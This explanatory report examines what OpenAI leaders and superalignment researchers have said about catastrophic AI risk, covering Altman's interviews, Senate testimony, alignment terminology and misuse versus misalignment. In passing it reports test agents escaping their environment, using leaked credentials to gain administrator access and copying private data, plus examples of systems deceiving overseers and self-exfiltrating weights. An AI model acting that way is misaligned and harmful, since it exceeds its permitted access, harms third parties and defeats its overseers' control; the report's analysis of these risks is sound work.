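# OpenAI leaders' and superalignment researchers' statements on catastrophic AI risk

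## The people, the company and the terms of the question

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced large AI models to the general public in late 2022. Its leaders have warned since its first day that the technology they are building could do enormous damage, and some have publicly endorsed the view that it could cause human extinction. They have also raised a great deal of money to build it. Researchers whose job was to reduce the danger have resigned, a few of them with public complaints. Readers need to know who these people are, what they meant and what else was going on at the company before inferring from the resignations that the warnings were insincere, or from the warnings that the researchers left out of fear.

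### A nonprofit that needed capital

OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit research company on 11 December 2015. OpenAI (2015) explained that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that when it did, there ought to be a leading laboratory free to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. The founders thought the possible benefits were hard to fathom, and the possible damage equally hard to imagine if people "built or used" such AI "incorrectly". Building AI badly and using it badly are different worries, and much of the later confusion comes from speakers who mean one and listeners who think they mean the other. Donors committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

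OpenAI's money did not last as expected. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to pay for research on a larger scale. At the end of 2024, OpenAI said in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares.

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the present arrangement, which dates from 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond its shareholders'). The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. It began with 26 percent of the shares, against roughly 27 percent for Microsoft and 47 percent for current and former employees and other investors. At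 the end of 2025 its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A charity thus still has formal control of the company, but the two boards began with nearly the same members. Every Foundation director also took a seat on the Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that oversees safety and security.

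### Four people

Sam Altman made most of the statements at issue. He was co-chair of OpenAI with Elon Musk in 2015 and has been chief executive since 2019, except for a few days in November 2023.

Greg Brockman was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe before taking the same post at OpenAI in 2015. He is now OpenAI's president.

Ilya Sutskever started as research director and later became chief scientist and a board member. In July 2023 he made controlling superintelligence his main research subject. That November he voted to fire Altman, then publicly said he regretted it and gave up his board seat. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. A month later he was starting his own company, Safe Superintelligence, according to *Ilya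 Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024). He became its chief executive in mid-2025, when Daniel Gross left for Meta, according to *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"* (The Decoder).

Jan Leike is the only non-founder among the four. He built early versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, at the AI laboratory DeepMind. He joined OpenAI in 2021, became head of alignment, and led the Superalignment team with Sutskever from July 2023. He resigned in May 2024 and within weeks joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

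### Timeline

- 11 December 2015: OpenAI's founders announce it as a nonprofit.
- 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary.
- January 2023: Altman tells an interviewer that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us".
- 22 May 2023: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever publish an essay on governing superintelligence.
- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team and promises it computing power.
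- November 2023: The board fires Altman. Staff rebel, and he returns within days.
- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike leave, and OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI adopts its present structure.
- June 2026: OpenAI files confidentially to sell shares to the public. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, give its latest valuation as $852 billion.
- September 2026: Altman rules out a listing that year and gives safety and alignment as the reason, as Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reported.
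- November 2026: Brockman tells a conference that he feels "extremely good about the business". Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, reports preparations for a listing in 2027.

### What the words mean

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, but developers and users can want different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science by more than 100 experts, leaves open whose intentions count. According to its glossary, they may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole, depending on context.

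Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever used the word for systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. Six weeks later, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever explained that they had focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they did not know how fast the technology would move and so chose to aim at the harder problem.

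Aligning systems smarter than humans is harder because human feedback works only as far as the human can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once a model writes programs too long and too strange for its raters to check, they start to reward whatever looks right, and training produces more of that. Leike and Sutskever posed the open problem: "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" They proposed building an automated researcher of roughly human ability and having it work on aligning stronger systems.

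Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, whether or not humanity recovers. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An engineered virus that killed three hundred million people would be catastrophic but very probably not existential, because civilisation would very probably survive it. An existential disaster need not kill anyone, for example if people lived in comfort but could never again overrule the machines that ran their world. In 2023, Leike and Sutskever named both forms of existential risk when they wrote of "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

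The term p(doom) is looser than any of these. It is a person's stated probability that AI leads to a disastrous outcome, often with no definition or date attached. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Conditions matter as much as definitions. Suppose someone sees a 40 percent chance that anybody builds superintelligence by 2040, and a 25 percent chance of disaster if they do. That person's p(doom) is 25 percent assuming superintelligence arrives by then, and 10 percent (0.4 × 0.25) without that assumption, counting only disasters by that route. The person could honestly give either figure, and a headline will usually quote it without the assumption. Leike's much-quoted range of 10 to 90 percent needs the same scrutiny.

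### Misuse, misalignment and the overlap

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system, on purpose or carelessly. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by who or what has the bad intent, and they count only deliberate harm as misuse. Their example of misuse is a hacker who asks an AI system for help attacking critical infrastructure and gets it. Their example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that pass human overseers' checks, even though the system has information showing they are wrong. This can happen even when all the people involved mean well.

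Some cases combine misuse and misalignment. For example, a model might tend to exceed its developers' limits on long tasks, and thieves might copy its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, after the developers notice the flaw but before they fix it. The thieves remove the safeguards, tell the model to make money and leave it running unsupervised, and it wrecks a payment network in the process. Either better security or better alignment would have prevented this. The theft is hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no publicly confirmed case of stolen weights as of December 2025, though it warns that thieves would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company. Shah and colleagues mention a variant in which the misaligned system recruits a malicious outsider to help get its weights out.

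Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants is more useful to someone who wants something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, although they think alignment methods without that side effect are possible in principle.

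OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on misalignment in future systems, while the company handled misuse, disinformation, bias and the safety of current products separately. An executive who said OpenAI was spending money on safety and a researcher who complained that safety was short of resources could therefore both be telling the truth.

### Three questions that are easy to merge

A statement about risk might be evidence of what the speaker believed, what the company prioritized, or why people left. Sutskever's last year at OpenAI shows that answering one of these questions may do little to settle the others.

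In May 2023 Sutskever and Altman both signed an essay that referred to existential risk. In November Sutskever voted to fire Altman. If both were sincere when they signed, they agreed about the danger, so that shared belief cannot explain their quarrel. Nor can we infer from it how many chips the Superalignment team received that autumn. An executive who believes AI could cause extinction may still give the chips to a product, on the theory that revenue keeps a careful company ahead of careless ones, while one who doesn't believe it may fund a safety team generously because the team attracts talent. Sutskever left in May 2024, after the failed attempt to remove his chief executive, which would be reason enough for many people to leave, whatever they thought about superintelligence or the team's budget.

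### The kinds of evidence

People usually speak unscripted in interviews, and a good interviewer can press them. Interviews also encourage vivid remarks, which are then quoted without the questions that prompted them. Testimony before a legislature is more deliberate. It is fully transcribed, and lying to the US Congress is a crime, but a witness whose company faces regulation has prepared with that regulation in mind. A milder tone at a hearing than in an earlier interview may reflect only the change of setting, so it is fairer to compare interviews with other interviews and hearings with other hearings.

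Signed documents tie exact words to named people on a known date. But several people usually draft them, so a phrase may not be any one person's wording, and a company can revise its own web pages. In the copy of the 2015 announcement in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the founders want AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from that sentence on OpenAI's site today.

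Stated probabilities are probably the least precise evidence, although they look the most precise. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", Axios reported. A figure still commits a speaker to more than "serious" or "real" does.

Records of how a company allocates resources, such as money and compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that AI work runs on), are the best guide to its priorities because they show what it gave up and for what. Outsiders rarely see these records, and Kahn had to rely on about half a dozen anonymous sources for information about the Superalignment team's compute. Even complete records would not establish what the executives believed.

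People who made statements on leaving OpenAI had worked inside the company, but they may also have had a grievance or joined a competitor. Silence is even harder to interpret. Until OpenAI began changing its exit terms in May 2024, departing staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the provision for taking back equity and that OpenAI had never used it. Someone who left without comment in those years may have had no complaint, or may have kept quiet to avoid losing a large sum of money.

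## What Altman said in interviews, from "lights out" to 2026

Altman made his most quoted remark about AI risk on 12 January 2023, six weeks after the launch of ChatGPT. The journalist Connie Loizos was interviewing him in San Francisco at an event for StrictlyVC, her venture capital newsletter, when someone in the audience asked for his best and worst cases for AI. His reply appears in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, which a member of the online forum LessWrong posted the following week after tidying up an automatic transcription, so small words may differ from the recording.

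### The answer, sentence by sentence

Altman described the good case first. He imagined AI systems helping people discover more in one year than in the previous seventy thousand, probes travelling across the universe, and enormous abundance. He said this case was "so unbelievably good that you sound like a really crazy person" when you talk about it. He thought it was important to say the bad case aloud too, and described it as "like lights out for all of us".

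Altman used the phrase "lights out" to describe how bad the bad case would be. Most listeners will take it to mean that everybody dies, and he said nothing to discourage that reading.

In the next sentence, Altman said that in the short term he worried more about "an accidental misuse case" in which someone gets hold of something "super powerful", but he broke off before saying what that person would do with it. He added that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil", and that the older school of AI safety thinkers reveal more about themselves than they intend when they describe what AGI will be like. He said he could see the accidental misuse case clearly and that it was "super bad".

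Shah and colleagues define misuse as deliberate, and by that definition "accidental misuse" is a contradiction. The phrase also leaves unclear whether the accident is something the person does or something the machine does once switched on.

Altman concluded from this worry that it was impossible to overstate the importance of AI safety and alignment work, and he wanted to see much more of it. The conclusion follows only loosely, because he had just been talking about people using systems badly, which is not the problem that alignment research mainly addresses. He may have meant "safety and alignment" as a general name for anything that makes AI less dangerous, or he may have been arguing loosely, as people often do on stage.

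In the last part of his answer, which got the least attention and is arguably the most contestable, Altman complained that people treat capabilities and alignment as "orthogonal vectors", meaning that progress in one brings no progress in the other. In that view, capabilities researchers are the bad people and alignment researchers the good ones. He thought the two kinds of work were "almost the same thing". "Deep learning is just gonna solve all of these problems," he said, referring to the training of large neural networks, the method behind ChatGPT. He said that progress on capabilities had helped OpenAI make its systems safer, and that safety work had also helped improve capabilities.

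He had given some reasons for this earlier in the interview. He said DeepMind's older approach had agents play games in which they tried to deceive and kill each other, which he thought could have gone in a bad direction. Language models, he said, understand language, so their developers can tell them in words which values to follow. He admitted that this worked only a little so far but said it would get better.

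This argument has some merit, because a model that cannot follow a complicated instruction cannot follow a complicated safety instruction either. But it compares each model with the one before it, and a weak model is harmless mostly because of its limited capabilities. A model should instead be judged by whether it is safe enough for the amount of damage it could do. If capability raises the possible damage faster than it improves the model's grasp of what people want, more capable models can be less safe by that standard.

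Altman gave no probability for the bad case and no date beyond "the short term", and he did not explain how "lights out" would happen. When Loizos asked how far away AGI was, he said the question got harder as AGI got closer, and that he expected a blurry, gradual transition. He most hoped for short timelines with a slow takeoff, in which AGI would arrive soon but then improve gradually, and he called this both the safest world and the most likely. One reader of the transcript was baffled by the claim that sooner would be safer. Asked about self-driving cars, Altman said AGI safety deserved separate study because "the irreversible situations are so easy to imagine", but he did not describe any.

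### What the press kept

Two weeks later Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*, quoted the good case and the bad case in Fortune magazine, under a headline that included "lights-out for all of us". Bove left out the nearer-term worry about misuse and the passage on alignment. The article also has Altman saying "worst case" where the transcript has "bad case", but this hardly matters because the questioner had asked for the worst. Bove's statement that even Altman called the technology's future a toss-up is a bigger problem, because a toss-up means even odds and Altman had described two extremes without saying how likely either was.

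In June of that year Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, did keep the misuse sentence. Her headline describes the 15 quotes as "charting his descent into sleepless panic", but they are not in date order. The list runs from January to June, returns to a Senate hearing in May and ends with an essay from February, so it does not show his alarm growing over time. Several entries concern disinformation, invented facts and lost jobs, which are real problems but not threats to human survival. The sleeplessness comes from a remark at an event in June, where Altman said he lost the most sleep over "the hypothetical idea" that OpenAI had already done something really bad by launching ChatGPT.

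By 2026, the two extremes were routinely quoted. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile commentary, quotes them without the sentence about misuse. It uses them to introduce a different charge, that even Altman's good case ends the human species because he expects people to merge with their machines.

Altman did say "lights out" that January, and he introduced it as something important to say, so the alarm in the headlines was not invented. But the headlines gave the impression that extinction was his greatest worry, when he had said that something else worried him more in the short term. They also made him seem more frightened by omitting his confidence that deep learning would solve the problem.

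### How short is the short term?

The best objection to Altman's answer came from a commenter on the transcript, who agreed that misuse would cause more of the harm in the short term but thought the short term "could be quite short". The commenter also did not think people were short-sighted enough to consider the harm from misuse comparable to, for example, a 3 percent risk of death within ten years. For about eight billion people, that risk means 240 million expected deaths, and fraud and propaganda would have to be extraordinarily harmful to match it.

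The commenter also argued that the line between misuse and misalignment can be blurry, which makes both positions more defensible. The commenter's example was a stolen OpenAI model that someone runs recklessly. OpenAI might call this misuse, although the model's misalignment is what makes it catastrophic for humanity. If Altman's "accidental misuse" includes such cases, his nearer-term worry partly overlaps with the safety researchers' worry, and the contrast he draws between them is much weaker.

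The remark about safety thinkers revealing themselves also annoyed the commenter. It implies that people who expect AI to behave badly are confessing how they would behave, and the commenter wrote that this either misunderstands the concern or is deliberately obtuse. That criticism seems fair, because an AI can be misaligned without malice or an awakening.

The same commenter put the chance that alignment concerns are "totally overblown" at about 50 percent, because the problems would either appear too late to matter or be very easy to fix. The commenter complained of overconfidence on both sides but worried more about Altman's, since an error in his direction could permanently disempower humanity. Another reader was more forgiving, noting that these were off-the-cuff remarks, which people hold to a lower standard than writing.

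### Earlier and later interviews

Altman was talking this way before OpenAI existed. In 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he told Mike Curtis in an interview at Airbnb's Open Air conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that people would build some great companies first. Taken literally, "probably most likely" means a chance above one half, but hardly anybody takes it literally. Shin called the remark at least partly a jest, and we can't infer from it what odds Altman had in mind. His concern was real, though. He said the same day that if he were Barack Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015) reported these comments in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that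 works on extreme risks from technology, and noted that $100 billion was four orders of magnitude more than the institute's own grant programme.

A year later he told The New Yorker that people would have to merge with AI or come into conflict with it. Truthdig quotes him as saying "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". This at least outlines a mechanism for harm, with the AI as an adversary. In 2023 he teased other people for imagining something rather similar.

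The podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed Altman in March 2023, two months after the StrictlyVC event. Altman still ranked his worries in the same order. In the passage that Shin quotes, his current fears were "disinformation problems or economic shocks", or some other trouble far beyond what anyone had prepared for, none of which required superintelligence. According to Salvo's *Sam Altman's Greatest Fear*, he thought alignment was solvable, but only with techniques that nobody had yet discovered. This was more cautious than his January remark that "it's just gonna get solved", though the two could be consistent if the missing techniques were themselves a kind of deep learning. Salvo paraphrases Altman rather than quoting him, so this is weak evidence of how strongly he put the point to Fridman.

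Altman's three interviews from 2025 do not show him growing calmer as OpenAI grew richer. In July he told the comedian and podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next", a remark that Lichtenberg (2025) put in the headline of *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*. In September he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he had not had a good night's sleep since ChatGPT launched. In *'I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched'*, Roytburg (2025) observed that Carlson wanted to see an "angst-filled" Altman, and that Altman spent about half an hour couching his fears.

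Then on 17 October the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in front of an audience at the Progress Conference, and the mood was quite different. The published summary of the Conversations with Tyler episode, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, lists topics such as whether GPT-6 would write great poetry, where the energy for computer chips would come from and how to revitalise St. Louis. On AI risk, Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover. In January 2023 he had likewise been more worried about accidents than about deliberate harm.

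Altman probably sounded gloomier in September than in October because Carlson was looking for dread and Cowen asked about lighter subjects such as St. Louis, rather than because his beliefs had changed that much.

### The Fortune interview of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (models that act on their own over many steps) when some of them escaped the test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models. According to OpenAI's report, as summarised in OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)*, an internal model reached the internet, found 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials, gained administrator permissions and copied private data into a public dataset. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 700 agents took part.

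In late July Altman told the podcast Invest Like the Best that this was the first safety incident he had felt viscerally. By Fortune's account, an AI system broke out during an evaluation, got into another company's system and returned an answer. Three and a half years earlier, Altman had ranked accidental misuse as his first concern, but this incident involved no outside user, and the AI had not turned evil. He said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself against the new capabilities, and that the hard part would be doing so without companies appearing to collude or to write rules to suit themselves.

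Altman was more relaxed on 23 August, when he talked to the podcaster David Senra for more than an hour, mostly about companies and products. In a Chinese version of the conversation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), he admitted that he had wrongly expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly. He said people and companies had changed their habits slowly, and he was partly glad because this made the transition smoother. He refused to call himself either an accelerationist or a safety advocate, and wanted developers to work out safety through real-world use.

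Nineteen days later, on Friday 11 September, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Shontell, interviewed Altman for an hour in San Francisco. That week, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned on Tuesday, saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and a senior colleague of his had publicly estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) said she had flown out to ask whether people could build more powerful AI safely, and what Altman would do if they could not.

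Altman told the interviewer, "We have not solved alignment," and said he believed no other laboratory had either. He was nervous about rumours that some people thought they had solved it well enough to continue training, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. He mocked the idea that training can continue because the model "is a nice guy". *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes him as saying in the same interview that he did not think OpenAI could push capabilities much further without progress on alignment, monitoring and understanding what a model is doing.

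Altman was asked whether there was a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and he answered that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk "unacceptable"*. He said that whether the figure, which came from the question, was "10 or eight or six", companies should act so as not to run any such risk, and that he believed they could. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* quotes him as saying it was "unacceptable to be taking like a 10% chance of killing everybody" before the end of the decade.

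That sentence sets a limit on what companies may do, not a forecast, so listing 10 percent as Altman's p(doom) misreads him. He also combined two separate claims. Bloomberg reported Coxon's fear that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" and the other Anthropic employee's figure of more than 10 percent "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Altman attached the second person's figure to Coxon's deadline, and a 10 percent risk by 2030 is much more alarming than the same risk by 2036.

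According to Mint, he added that OpenAI had not taken a risk of that size and would not. Yet he did not know how to estimate the risk. Both claims can be true. An engineer who cannot say how likely a bridge is to fall may still be sure that the chance is below one in ten, but the engineer could explain why. Altman's reason seems to have been that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, posed no existential threat. That reason does not apply to the unreleased models, which he thought so powerful that the company needed to do more safety work before going further.

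Altman still did not advocate stopping. He compared the moment to the Industrial Revolution, when many people feared the machines and wanted a pause, and said he would not go back to the world before it. He expected AI to eventually help cure all diseases.

In an interview with Politico a few weeks later, Altman set a different limit on acceptable risk. He said the world should accept "some bad things" in exchange for the technology's benefits, and that he would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams. He would not, however, accept "really catastrophic risk" such as "a serious loss of control to AI". The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports both positions, although its headline suggests only the first. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*, also puts the bad things in the headline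 and the limit in smaller type. In January 2023, by contrast, the press had reported his mention of catastrophe and dropped the qualification.

### Whether the tone changed

The severity of the worst case Altman described in interviews hardly changed. In 2015 he spoke of the end of the world, in 2023 of "lights out", and in 2026 of AI killing everybody. He also consistently feared concentrated power. In January 2023 he wanted several AGIs in the world so that nobody became too powerful, and in July 2026 he was terrified that people would use real fears about AI to argue that only a small group should have it. On Raj Shamani's podcast, he named losing control to AI and one party gaining too much power as the two ways things could go badly wrong, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*.

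The evidence that Altman's tone softened in between is weak. He was mild in the Cowen interview, but he had sounded worried in interviews with Von and Carlson in the three months before it. He has given so many interviews that selective quotation could make him seem calm or alarmed in almost any year.

By September 2026, though, he had changed his position on how safety advances, and the host's manner does not easily explain the change. He described to Fortune a situation in which a company gets far ahead on capabilities and falls behind on alignment, and he gave it as a reason to hold back. That could not happen if the two were almost the same thing. His priorities also shifted. In 2023 he worried most about misuse, at least in the short term, but by October 2026 he considered a good deal of misuse an acceptable tradeoff and loss of control unacceptable. The comparison is not exact, because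 the "super bad" accident he had in mind in 2023 was presumably worse than a scam. The most likely cause is the one he gave, the Hugging Face incident, though a week of headlines about a rival's researcher must also have made reassurance sound foolish.

The StrictlyVC answer shows that Altman had extinction in mind, and would say so in public without a script, four months before he testified to the Senate, so he cannot have picked up the idea for the hearing. It does not show how strongly he believed it, since he could have said "lights out" with a 1 percent chance in mind or a 40 percent chance. He may also have known that talk of world-ending technology would not put off investors, at a time when Microsoft was reportedly about to put $10 billion into the company. He broke off mid-sentence just as he was about to say what someone would do with a super powerful system, and we cannot tell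 whether he had a scenario in mind.

Promises made in interviews are more useful because people can check them later. Altman told Fortune that he would happily stand in front of his investors, apologize and make a decision "extremely against your financial interest" if the good of humanity required it. OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models for about two weeks that August, which was a real pause but a small test of such a large promise.

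## What Altman told the Senate and the United Nations

On 16 May 2023, four months after his "lights out" answer, Altman testified under oath before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University known for his criticism of current AI. The remarks most relevant to catastrophic risk came early in the hearing. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023).

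### "Biggest nightmare"

The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had said in his opening statement that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. In his first round of questions, he quoted a line from a 2015 essay in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs. He asked Altman what his own biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

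The quoted line is hard to read as a remark about employment, but Altman did not correct the senator or name a nightmare. He said that he expected a significant impact on jobs, though its shape was hard to predict, and that there would be "far greater jobs on the other side". He called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs.

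Montgomery checked that the question was about jobs, then talked about retraining. Marcus disagreed with Altman's optimism about employment, but said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", Marcus said, and he thought the answer was relevant. Blumenthal asked whether Altman wanted to respond.

Altman said that OpenAI had tried to be very clear about the magnitude of the risks. His worst fear was that "the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen "in a lot of different ways", none of which he described, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him, said he hoped the rest of the industry would follow his example, and turned to the next senator.

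### The written testimony

Witnesses also submit a written statement, which a company can prepare carefully in advance. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, covered privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the labour market. The statement does not mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence. Altman described AGI as the subject of OpenAI's mission and as something its nonprofit would govern, but not as a danger.

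In his Senate statement, Altman came closest to catastrophic risk in a sentence about testing future models for capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". He also mentioned that the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had tested GPT-4's ability "to carry out certain autonomous actions", but he didn't explain the purpose of the test. OpenAI announced a team to align superintelligence seven weeks later, but the word "alignment" occurs only twice in the statement, once in that group's name and once where Altman praises Microsoft's "unique alignment with our values".

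Altman's spoken answer was vague, but "significant harm to the world" is a bigger claim than anything in his prepared text. He made it only because Marcus pushed him.

Altman's requests for regulation were much more specific. He wrote that companies should test their most powerful models internally and externally before release and publish the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". Experts from many fields should keep the safety standards up to date, and governments should look at how to apply licensing worldwide, including through intergovernmental oversight. In the hearing he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for such oversight, while admitting that the idea sounded naive. He thought the United States could make it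 work because of its power over the companies and the supply of chips.

It was unusual for a chief executive to ask for this. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations pleading with Congress to regulate them. Some critics suspected that licences would mostly keep out OpenAI's competitors. Altman asked for more regulation than Montgomery, who represented the other company on the panel, did. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI and opposed "regulating the technology itself", which a licence to develop a model would do.

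### Evasion, or a fair answer?

Given what Altman knew, his omission looks like evasion. He had written the 2015 line, so he knew it was not about jobs, and he could have corrected Blumenthal in one sentence. He did not describe his worst fear, though he was specific about other worries. A few minutes later, he told Senator Josh Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade people, including with "one-on-one" interactive disinformation, was among his areas of greatest concern.

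A charitable reading is that Altman thought he was being asked about jobs. Blumenthal had asked two questions at once, and people often answer the last one. The second question, whether Altman shared his concern, was about jobs. Blumenthal had already suggested that interpretation, and Montgomery also took the question to be about jobs.

The transcript supports the charitable reading of Altman's first answer but offers little support for that reading of his second. By then Marcus had made clear that the question was what Altman feared most, and Altman answered without interruption. "Significant harm to the world" could describe a wave of fraud or the death of everyone, so he could say it under oath without telling the senators which he meant.

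Altman did address the subject later in the hearing, when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, intentionally or not, "to kill all of us", and asked what they would do about it. Altman proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, independent audits, and tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Such a test would not be needed to protect jobs. Because Kennedy had told him to accept the hypothetical, his answer isn't evidence of how likely he thought it was. But he did describe a mechanism, which he had not done when answering Blumenthal.

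Altman seems to have been willing to discuss extreme danger as a problem for regulators but reluctant to name it as his own fear. He probably wanted to avoid the headline "OpenAI chief tells Senate AI could kill everyone" the next day, though that is a guess. It is less likely that he wanted to conceal the fear from senators, because six days later he put his name to the essay with Brockman and Sutskever that refers to existential risk.

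### The Commerce Committee, May 2025

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gives the subject as how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

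Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, attacked the kind of regulation Altman had requested two years earlier in his opening statement. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz said America had to beat China and should not copy Europe's "command and control policies". He complained that President Biden's executive order had cast AI as dangerous, and that many in the industry "foolishly have supported such paternalism".

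Altman, the first witness to speak, dropped his script, saying that Cruz's remarks had inspired him. "I do not want to live in Europe either," he said. He told a story about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis during the internet boom, and said he hoped some child was up late in the same attic with ChatGPT.

Altman's prepared statement had three sentences on safety. He wrote that AGI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe, that the capabilities that made it useful would also create "new risk areas", and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly and led the industry in transparency. As in 2023, he did not mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence. He wrote that "the stakes could not be higher" in reference to whether American or authoritarian AI would prevail.

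*Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman stressed to "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers" that ill-considered rules must not slow America's AI efforts. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described the hearing as "a notable shift in posture" for leaders such as Altman.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell asks all four witnesses for a yes or no on whether the country needs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to support the development of AI standards. Su, Intrator and Smith answer yes, but Altman answers, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." In 2023, he wrote that OpenAI appreciated NIST's work on AI risk and was researching how to apply it to its models.

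Catastrophic risk was at most a minor topic at the hearing. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a summary of the hearing by the Washington consultancy Tiber Creek Group, lists export controls, energy, data privacy, deepfakes, copyright, the workforce and wireless connectivity among the topics discussed, but not catastrophic or existential risk. The summary may have left out a passing remark, so this does not prove that nobody mentioned it.

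### The two hearings side by side

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Judiciary subcommittee, Democratic chair | Commerce, Republican chair |
| Purpose | Writing rules for AI | Removing regulatory barriers and beating China |
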